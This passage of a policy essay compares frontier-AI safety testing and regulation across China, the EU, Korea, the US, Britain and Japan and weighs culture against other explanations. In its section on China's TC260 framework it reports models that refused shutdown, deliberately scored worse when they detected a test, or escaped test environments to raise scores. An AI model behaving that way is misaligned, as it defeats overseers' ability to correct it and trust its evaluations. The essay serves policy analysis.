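Britain's Conservative government expected to follow its 2023 white paper with a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the paper's principles, but it never introduced one. In February 2024 it instead asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI.

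The approach works best where a regulator already has strong powers. That same month, the data protection regulator ordered the leisure centre operator Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to check when its staff came to work. It found that the company had not shown this was necessary or proportionate, since staff could have used ID cards. The order relied on data protection law that Britain had kept from the EU, not on the white paper. That law allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

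The same inherited law gives most force to the fifth British principle, contestability and redress, through its right to contest automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 lets organisations automate more decisions but keeps that right. Britain therefore has an enforceable version of one of its AI principles, but the rule came from the EU and predates the principle.

Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to go further. One sentence of its manifesto committed it to both binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The new government repeated the first promise more cautiously in the King's Speech that month, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The second promise became law in June 2025,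 when the Data (Use and Access) Act made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

The same party made both promises to the same voters, so British culture cannot explain why only one became law within a year. The politics of the two were very different. Hardly anyone defends the makers of sexual deepfakes, while the government was trying to attract investment from the companies that build frontier models.

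Britain's foreign policy does not fit a Western bloc either. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the EU, China, Japan and South Korea all signed.

### Are liberty and dignity separate traditions?

A good reply is that "Western" is too coarse a category. James Whitman, a legal scholar at Yale, argued in 2004 that the West has two cultures of privacy. In his account, continental Europeans see privacy as part of personal dignity and worry most about exposure by the media, while Americans see it as part of liberty and worry most about intrusion by the state. Applied to AI, the argument would be that Europe protects people from companies to preserve their dignity, while America leaves companies alone to preserve liberty.

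The distinction is real and fits parts of the record. Under both Biden and Trump, federal agencies have had duties to test AI and offer appeals, while private companies have had far fewer duties. Du's label for the American approach, "market-driven", also fits. But Du applied it to documents that include Biden's executive order, and a label that covers both that order and its revocation can't explain why either happened.

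The reply only renames the difference in laws unless it yields a prediction that could turn out false. One such prediction would be that Congress will be slow to protect dignity against private individuals and companies. But in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House had passed it 409 to 2. All three jurisdictions now have binding rules against this harm, and the United States and Britain acted a year before the EU added its own ban to the AI Act.

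Americans who are refused a loan have been entitled to the specific reasons since the 1970s, about forty years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The cultural explanation should predict instead that Europeans will have a right to explanations and Americans will not. The European right does cover many more kinds of decision, but that looks more like a difference between general laws and laws for single industries than between valuing dignity and valuing liberty.

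Britain is also a problem for the reply. Its common law is one of the sources of the American idea of liberty, so it should regulate like the United States. It did so on frontier models, at least until the end of 2025, but its rules on personal data are much closer to the EU's because it was a member when the EU adopted its data protection law. A theory of two traditions would have to group Britain with the United States on models and with the EU on data, and there is no way to know that without first looking at the laws.

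Congress's decision on the MONITOR Act will be the best test of the liberty account, because the act would forbid a company to release its model without official approval, the kind of rule a tradition of liberty should oppose most. If Congress passed it, the United States would have a stricter rule on releasing frontier models than the EU, and the liberty account would have failed on its strongest prediction. If Congress rejected it and passed a law based on disclosure and audits, the account would gain some support, although heavy lobbying by AI companies would be expected to produce the same result.

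## What safety testing does each country require?

Nearly all the principles documents include safety, and the American and British ones put it first. The American Blueprint said that AI systems should undergo testing before deployment. Yet neither the US federal government nor Britain requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it. China and the EU require tests, though China's principles open with harmony and the EU's with human autonomy.

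The table compares the rules for general-purpose models in early December 2026. The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used in training.

| | Who must test | When | Main harms | Who sees the results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public services able to influence opinion | Before launch and after major updates | Prohibited content, discrimination, violations of rights | The internet regulator | The company cannot complete its filing |
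| EU | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Before and after release | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand changes or a recall |
| Korea | Companies with systems at or above 10^26 | Throughout the system's life | Risks that the company identifies | The science ministry | An order, then a fine for defying it |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Large developers above 10^26 | By release, with incident reports afterwards | Catastrophes involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | The public, in summary, and state officials | A penalty for breaking the company's own framework |
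| US federal government | Nobody, except by agreement | Before and after release | National security risks | The government and the developer | The developer decides |
| Britain | Nobody, except by agreement | Before and after release | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | The institute and the developer, with some results public | The developer decides |
| Japan | Nobody | At any time | Ten subjects, from toxic output to security | Whoever runs the test | The developer decides |

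### China's test before launch

In China, a company needs a security assessment before it can offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise society. It also has to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company tests the model itself or hires someone to test it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with materials such as its blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the model with their own questions before accepting the filing. The assessment requirement has no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot can need the same assessment as a frontier model.

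*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets out the method as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But officials use it to support filing and testing, and a company that ignored it could expect trouble with its filing. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the organisations that helped write it.

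The standard has 31 types of risk in five groups. To prepare for the assessment, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions and compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The standard sets a minimum number for each type of risk, which gives these totals for each group:

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
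| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | 140 | None |
| Errors in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 | None |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The company decides how to distribute the remaining 870 questions and 7,500 keywords.

The core socialist values group makes up about a quarter of the types and at least a fifth of the questions, but only three of its eight types are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. At least 150 of the 2,000 questions must cover these three types, a third of the minimum for discrimination. The group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most AI companies anywhere would try to filter.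 It has a larger share of the keyword library, accounting for 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords with a set subject.

To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also use software to check answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

With a single pass mark for all types, a model can pass even if it fails every question of one type. Suppose 50 of a company's 2,000 questions are about separatism. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5 percent and pass. The CAC can run its own tests, though, and would probably reject such a model.

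Assessors also test when the model refuses to answer, using questions drawn from two further banks of at least 500 each. The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, on core socialist values and discrimination, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. The model may refuse at most 5 percent of those drawn, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

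Companies must also check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. After filtering, at least 96 percent of a manually checked sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable. In a note on its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

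None of the 31 types specifically covers loss of human control or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An assessor could perhaps fail an answer about making a weapon as "other content prohibited by laws", but companies don't have to write any questions on the subject.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee behind the 2025 standard, had already addressed these risks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document directed companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Dropping it probably changed little in practice, since the 2024 test questions covered the same kinds of content risk.

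### Frontier risks in China's voluntary documents

Chinese officials address frontier risks mostly through guidance. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and the second in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as non-binding, but perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version also suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations to prevent loss of control.

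Sheehan and Singer found that China had written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they did not expect that to change. But they thought China would probably turn this sort of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. China had already done so for labelling AI-generated content.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One section covers models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Its examples include models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee adds that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. Companies can meet every pass mark in GB/T 45654 without testing for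 any of these behaviours.

Chinese state bodies have started to build safety tests. In February 2026, a research academy under the industry ministry extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. At a meeting in June, the State Council had called for better testing and certification systems, which *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (Trivium China, 2026) interprets as preparation for controlling model releases. If that is right, China may soon have an official test for frontier risks, but the meeting itself did not require such testing.

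People outside the government seldom see how Chinese models perform on safety tests. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The low figures show a lack of publication more than a lack of testing, because the companies may have tested the other models privately and must have assessed many of them for the CAC.

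### The EU, Korea and the American states

The provider of a model above the EU's threshold must manage systemic risks, notify the Commission and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document its adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, people try to make a model misbehave, for example by presenting a request for a dangerous recipe as part of a novel.

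The article doesn't specify when to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Recital 114* stresses evaluation before the model first goes on the market. It allows internal or independent testers, "as appropriate", so a provider can do much of the testing itself.

The Code of Practice adds detail to the EU's rules for companies that have signed it. It covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then report to the AI Office on whether the model stays within that limit. These risks are much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about than the subjects of China's tests are, but the EU has no question bank or pass mark, and companies have far more say over how hard the testing is.

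Korea may use more than compute to decide which AI systems are subject to safety requirements. Baker Botts, an American law firm, reports that a draft of the science ministry's detailed notice combined the 10^26 compute threshold with risk-based criteria. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launch, especially for large-scale systems.

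Korea may have been the first single country to put safety duties for frontier AI into national law, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since the beginning of January 2026, three weeks before Korea's. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described Korea's duties as a world first, which is accurate only if the comparison is limited to the national laws of single countries.

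California includes later fine-tuning when it counts the computing operations used to train a model. A large developer there must explain in its safety framework how it will assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The harms to assess include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

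California doesn't prescribe a test, so one company might promise months of work by outside biologists and another might promise a short internal review. But because the summaries are public, researchers and journalists can compare the two, which they can't do with the reports Chinese companies file.

### Testing by agreement

The main federal tester in the United States is a Commerce Department centre that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. It announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements, signed on 5 May, cover evaluation before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

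Developers may give the centre versions of a model with some or all safeguards removed. A model that refuses to help make a weapon may still contain the information needed to make one, and someone could later find a way around the refusals, so evaluators need to test for that information directly. The Chinese assessment, by contrast, mostly measures the finished service's output.

The White House has since tried to organise this testing without making it compulsory. After Trump's June order, officials negotiated voluntary release standards with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a testing framework, but it did not disclose the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework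 was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether it can fail.

By November, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Political influence is a particular problem for voluntary testing because no statute specifies what evaluators must look for or publish.

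Britain's main testing body, the AI Security Institute, also depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, but it cannot demand access to a model or block its release. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. At the renaming, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, even though fairness is one of Britain's five AI principles and testing for bias is one of the most obvious ways to assess it.

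Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, has mostly written guidance on how companies can test their own systems. Its 2024 evaluation guide has six aims, the first of which is human-centredness, and lists ten subjects to evaluate under them, including toxic output, manipulation, fairness and privacy. Japan has therefore turned human-centredness into a fairly concrete safety test, but no one has to carry it out. The government is preparing a bill that could make some testing unavoidable, because a company can hardly ensure that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks without testing it.

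### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a large Chinese company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations, offers it to the public in all six jurisdictions, and publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The training compute is three times the European threshold but 30 percent of the Korean and American ones.

| | Compulsory safety test? | What the company has to do |
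|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Test for the 31 risks and file the results before launch |
| EU | Yes | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it adversarially and report serious incidents |
| Korea | No | Meet transparency duties, plus others if customers use the model in high-impact areas |
| United States | No | Nothing under the state frontier laws; federal testing is voluntary |
| Britain | No | Nothing specific to frontier models; it can agree to testing |
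| Japan | No | Cooperate with government measures; it can follow the voluntary guide |

The two compulsory tests would hardly overlap. The company's Chinese report would cover how the chatbot answers questions about separatism, defamation and discrimination based on occupation. The European test would mainly assess whether the chatbot could help someone cause large-scale harm. Results on discrimination might be useful in both places, because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, but the company could not submit either report in place of the other.

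Evaluators in the other countries would not need the company's permission to test the model after release, because the weights are public. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and published results critical of them. Agreements matter most for models that companies keep on their own servers and for testing before release.

The model's size largely determines which countries require tests:

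| Training compute | Where safety testing or risk assessment is compulsory |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | China |
| 3 × 10^25 | China, EU |
| 2 × 10^26 | China, EU, Korea, California (and New York from January 2027) |

The last row is for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a system that meets any further Korean criteria. The company would have to train its 3 × 10^25-operation model for another 7 × 10^25 operations to reach the Korean and American thresholds.

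### Do the groups follow cultural lines?

China and the EU, which Fung and Etienne treated as opposites, both require a test for the model in the example. Japan, Korea, the United States and Britain do not. At 2 × 10^26 operations, Korea and California also require one, so both East Asia and the United States are divided. Nobody would expect this pattern from the countries' Confucian or Western traditions.

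This is only mild evidence against the cultural account. Three East Asian and three Western jurisdictions form 15 possible pairs, nine of which include one from each region, so a mixed pair would turn up 60 percent of the time even if culture had no influence. The shift in the groups at a higher threshold is stronger evidence, because a country's culture does not depend on how much compute a company uses.

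The cultural account is more accurate about what the tests cover. Only China requires a test of whether a model's answers conform to an official list of values. But the Chinese standard refers to core socialist values and never mentions harmony. Its largest guaranteed block of questions is about discrimination, which Fung and Etienne considered the main concern of European ideas about fairness. Of the four main risks in Europe's Code of Practice, only manipulation follows directly from the value of human autonomy. The other three are weapons, hacking and loss of control.

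Governments with very different principles have also come to worry about much the same frontier risks. The European code, California's law, the American and British institutes, and China's voluntary TC260 framework all address weapons and cyberattacks. The framework's preface gives "putting people first" (以人为本) as a guiding idea, which is close to Japan's human-centredness. If China introduces compulsory certification, its test questions will show whether officials have carried these concerns over from the framework or kept to the content risks in the 2025 standard.

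## What else could explain the differences in regulation?

China and the EU require companies to test AI models, although their principles open with different values. Japan and Britain require no such tests, even though their principles include safety. Something besides the stated values must explain at least part of this pattern, and there are five main candidates.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
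|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | Governments extend the powers and agencies they already have | New AI rules resemble the country's older laws |
| Hosting or buying | Governments protect developers at home and regulate those abroad | Strict rules where most frontier models are foreign |
| Competition between states | Governments avoid burdens that their rivals do not impose | Looser rules when a rival seems to be catching up |
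| Copying | Drafters borrow foreign clauses and thresholds | The same odd details in several laws |
| Shocks | A new capability or an incident pushes officials to act | Several governments change course after the same event |

### Institutions and existing powers

Governments usually start regulating a new technology with the laws, staff and inspectors they already have. China's government had broad powers over online information before chatbots existed, and it extended them to AI. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* describes China's AI regulation as several layers of rules, on data protection, copyright and AI itself, that balance innovation against national security, content control and social stability. The EU built its AI Act on product-safety law, and Britain left AI to its existing regulators.

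Political institutions predict the form of the rules much better than their strictness. China is a one-party state and the EU is a union of democracies, yet both have compulsory tests, while democratic Britain and Japan have none. Institutions also change slowly, so they can't easily explain why Japan rejected penalties in January 2025 and proposed them in November 2026. They help explain how fast a policy can change, because an American president can act by executive order but the Japanese government needs a vote in parliament.

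### Hosts and buyers

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A government that hosts them gains jobs, tax revenue and military advantages, so it has reasons to regulate them lightly. A government that mainly buys foreign AI faces many of the same risks but has less industry to protect. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and Japan's planned bill both fit this account.

The exceptions are serious, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, the first American state to pass a law on frontier models. China also hosts many leading developers and makes them test their chatbots before launch.

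Buyers also have a reason to be lenient, because the seller's government can cut off the supply. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos model over safety. Two weeks later it let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports an August warning from Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of Korea's presidential AI council. Ha said such export controls could return at any time, so Korea must keep building its own AI. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes the same fear behind Korea's plans for a domestic cybersecurity model. The European Commission instead negotiated with Anthropic, and on 1 June it confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs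 AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

A regulator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to fine it. The theory therefore predicts strict rules if a buyer mainly fears harm, and lenient ones if it mainly fears losing access. A more precise version might predict strict rules for ordinary chatbots, which many companies sell, and lenient ones for the few models that can find serious security flaws. Japan's bill counts against that version because its duties would fall on the most capable models.

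### Competition between states

The best evidence that competition weakens rules is the American order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models. More than a week earlier, Trump had cancelled a stricter version, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The signed order asks companies for access to their models about a month before release, down from 90 days in the earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that David Sacks, a White House adviser who used to run its AI policy, had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary.

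The effect of competition is hard to separate from the effect of lobbying here. CIO Dive attributes the cancellation of the first version to industry pushback, and a company that dislikes a rule has an incentive to say the rule will help China.

Companies don't always want the weakest rules either, since a predictable duty may cost a developer less than a sudden ban. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by late June, some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

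Competition between companies and countries seems to set the general direction of Japanese policy without deciding each rule. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is subtitled "A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity", and only one of its four sections on specific measures is about governance. But Japan planned penalties while still trying to catch up. If competition were the main cause, rules should have loosened everywhere in 2026, because competition continued.

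### Copying

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. California, New York and Korea all adopted the same number after Trump revoked the order. The match suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Drafters who wanted a power of ten that covered only the largest models had perhaps three realistic choices, so two drafters choosing at random would agree about a third of the time. The exception for artistic works in Korea's labelling rule is better evidence of copying, because its wording is so close to the EU's.

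Borrowing does not follow cultural lines. Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes, in *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy*, a report from 2024, compared five countries with jurisdictions that had moved earlier:

| Country | Closest model for its approach to risk |
|---|---|
| Brazil | EU |
| South Korea | Canada |
| Japan, Israel and Singapore | Britain and the United States |

No one would have paired Korea with Canada or Japan with Britain on the basis of Confucian tradition. The Korean bill in that comparison had no sanctions for non-compliance, although the final Act has fines, so the drafters settled on a Canadian-style category of AI before they settled on penalties.

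Copying explains what a law contains better than why a government passed it. It also doesn't explain why governments borrow some parts of a law and not others. Korea adopted much of Europe's transparency rule but set a maximum fine hundreds of times smaller. Something else must explain that choice, perhaps industrial policy or culture.

### The Mythos shock and the dates

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Bhutia recounts in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that Anthropic gave access to a few critical organisations so they could first repair weaknesses in their own systems. A week later OpenAI restricted a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic said that Mythos, when directed to, could find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws with little further human guidance (Computer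 Weekly, 2026).

If this shock changed regulation, governments should have changed course after April and should have given hacking as a reason.

| Government | What it did after April 2026 | Link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Order on voluntary early access; temporary block on Mythos | The order names no model, but the block was about Mythos itself |
| Japan | Revised AI plan in July; outline of penalties in November | News agencies link the plan to Mythos; the outline is partly about cyberattacks |
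| Korea | Bills to amend the AI Basic Act; domestic security model | One bill cites powerful models in general; the policy chief cites the American block |
| EU | Access agreement in June; postponed duties for high-risk AI in July | The agreement is about Mythos; officials gave other reasons for the delay |
| China | More work on safety tests; plans for a general AI law | No clear link |
| Britain | Still no law on frontier models | None |

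The American case is strong, but according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Mythos led the administration to speed up work on AI policy that it had already begun. Senior officials met Anthropic's chief executive in April to discuss the model, among other subjects. They also wanted federal agencies to have more access to it so the agencies could look for flaws in their own networks.

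The order's content points to the same cause. Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Biden's order had used training compute for a similar purpose. The new order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. Officials worried mainly about bias or misinformation would have been unlikely to design the order this way.

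Japan's timeline fits the shock explanation less well. According to Cabinet Office slides from April 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for an expanded AI plan, including "institutional reform", on 19 December 2025. A working group on the social framework for AI met four times between 18 February and 23 March, and another group was already discussing how to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute. The draft plan of June gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Computer Weekly described this in the context of Mythos, but the idea was on the agenda weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

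Mythos therefore can't have started the revision of Japan's plan, but it may have changed the revision's direction. Takaichi had asked for institutional reform alongside training and data strategy in an investment roadmap, which doesn't sound like a request for penalties. By May, policymakers were considering measures against threats from Mythos and similar models, according to MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI*. The plan the cabinet adopted in July warned of a growing threat of cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). The duty to prevent such attacks, with penalties for companies that defy orders, came four months later.

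Members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety, and its sponsors argue that high-performance models have made such threats real. Two others would limit what AI agents may do and require security reviews before public bodies use AI. But another would exempt simple photo editing from the labelling rule, and one would make it easier to train on data that is not personal. In November the presidential AI council decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Taken together, the bills look more like ordinary repairs to a new law than a reaction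 to the shock, though the tougher ones alone could suggest such a reaction.

Timing alone is weak evidence in any of these countries, because governments now change AI policy so often that most would have done something within eight months of any date. The content of the policies is stronger evidence. The American order, the Japanese outline and the Korean security bill all deal with hacking or cyber threats, although the three governments started from quite different principles.

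The Mythos shock reached every government in the same month, so it can explain when rules changed but not why they differ. It also can't explain the binding rules for frontier models that the EU, Korea and California all had before April. The responses afterwards followed national habits. The American president used an executive order and export powers, while Japan formed a working group of experts and planned a bill. Shocks and institutions together therefore explain regulation better than either does alone.

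Australia shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a shock from copying. The AI Policy Observatory's *All country summaries* describes its policy in March 2026 as a national plan to gain from AI, spread the benefits and keep people safe. By November the government was pursuing a law to require risk assessments and incident reports, which ZDNet Korea described as following the EU and the large American states. Australia changed course after Mythos, but the duties it moved towards were ones other places had already adopted.

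### What the statistics measure

Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, made the most direct count of what AI rules contain. They and their colleagues at Digital Policy Alert took 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. They tagged every provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement, then assigned each type to one of the OECD's five principles.

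| OECD principle | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Over 40% in the EU's AI Act, over 30% in the United States |
| Human rights and fairness | Over 30% in China, the highest share |
| Robustness and safety | About 20% in every jurisdiction |
| Transparency | Over 25% outside China, the EU and the United States |
| Inclusive growth | Lowest overall; just over 10% in the United States, where it was highest |

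Governments weigh the principles differently, but they differ least on safety. China also has the largest share for human rights and fairness in the count, which fits poorly with the usual cultural labels. But that category is broad and may include rules that Chinese officials would describe as protecting social order.

The study measured how much of the text each principle takes up, so a requirement with a fine of 3 percent of turnover counts the same as one with no fine. Several of the texts were still bills in April 2024, including Canada's, which never became law. Japan and Britain were not in the sample, so the study can't show whether their principles led to different priorities.

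Researchers have also used regressions and correlations to study the effects of national culture, but mostly on things other than regulation. Most of these studies use scores devised by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which rate countries on dimensions such as individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how threatened they feel by unknown situations).

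Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) compared countries' cultural scores with how ready their governments are for AI. Readiness was higher in countries that score high on individualism and long-term orientation, and lower in those that score high on power distance and uncertainty avoidance. *Why Do Enterprises Adopt AI?* (Radu, 2026) addresses its title question with a regression on 31 European countries. Neither study tests whether culture predicts regulation, because a country can be ready for AI, and use a lot of it, under either strict or loose rules.

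Average public opinion does not seem to explain why China and the United States have such different AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured support for regulating AI in countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, and adjusted for age, education, income and other factors. Average support was almost identical in China and the United States, at about 0.3 points below the baseline country in both.

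But the answer changes when the measure is whether someone scored 5 or higher on the scale. On that measure, China was above the baseline (a coefficient of 0.311) and the United States was below it (−0.482). The gap of 0.793 means the odds of strong support were about 2.2 times as high in China as in the United States (e^0.793). A researcher could therefore argue that attitudes matter by citing this result, or that they don't by citing the first one.

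National averages also hide most of the variation. *Conditional Values* (2026) grouped people by their values and found that favourable and unfavourable views of AI varied more within the groups than between them. It warns policymakers against using a generic national culture score to infer how people will receive AI.

Laws may influence attitudes too. AEI's *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* found that people in more democratic countries trusted AI firms slightly less with their data, while EU membership raised trust by about 6 percent. The EU's data protection law may have caused that extra trust. If it did, a researcher who saw that Europeans were more trusting and had strict rules might wrongly conclude that their trust had led to the rules.

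### Why the data cannot separate culture from institutions

No one seems to have run a regression that explains binding AI rules by culture, wealth and type of government together, and the small number of cases would make the results hard to trust. A regression on six jurisdictions with five explanatory variables and a constant has six unknowns and six data points, so it would fit the data perfectly even if the variables were random numbers.

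Adding countries does little to separate the effects of culture and institutions if the two vary together. Suppose individualism and democracy had a correlation of 0.9 across countries. The variance of each estimated effect would be 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were unrelated. A study would then need nearly 160 countries to match the precision of a 30-country study in which they were unrelated. Even with that many countries, there would be little variation in regulation to explain, because most of the world's countries have no binding rules for frontier models.

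Countries also copy clauses from each other's regulations, which makes the effective sample even smaller because a copied clause is not independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s as an objection to comparisons of marriage customs.

Researchers often control for constant differences between countries by studying how each country changes over time, but this also removes the effect of culture if culture is constant. *The Role of a Nation's Culture in the Country's Governance* (2021), which relates Hofstede's scores to the quality of government, treats culture as unchangeable and gives each country a single score, so its measure of culture would cancel out in such a study.

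### The best case for culture

Culture could still strongly affect regulation without appearing in the wording of principles. It may have shaped a country's institutions long before AI existed, and it may affect what voters will tolerate and how officials enforce rules. Ziosi and colleagues report that Japan relies largely on a historical "net of trust" between government and business, in which officials expect companies to comply. This trust could influence a Japanese company more than all of Japan's 2019 principles, none of which has it as a heading.

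If culture shapes institutions and institutions shape AI rules, a regression that controls for institutions will show no separate effect of culture, even though culture was the original cause. A null result from that regression would therefore not refute the cultural account.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, institutions have other origins besides culture. Britain, for example, has its data protection law because it was once an EU member. Second, regional culture is too broad to explain the differences within East Asia. Dremliuga found in *Regulatory Principles of Development, Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the principles of China, Japan, Korea and Singapore were considerably similar and gave priority to the welfare of society and the state. But these countries' rules range from compulsory tests before launch to voluntary guidance. Anyone defending a cultural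 explanation has to point to something narrower, such as the relationship between Japanese ministries and companies, and say what it predicts.

Several kinds of evidence could separate culture from its rivals:

- **Enforcement inside the EU.** All 27 member states apply the same AI Act, so differences in wording can't explain differences in enforcement. If authorities with similar budgets and similar cases punish companies very differently, and the pattern matches older surveys of attitudes to authority, culture probably affects enforcement.
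- **Japanese companies abroad.** If a culture of compliance matters, Japanese firms should follow voluntary advice more often than their competitors even in Europe or the United States. If their relationship with Japanese ministries matters, they should do so mainly at home.
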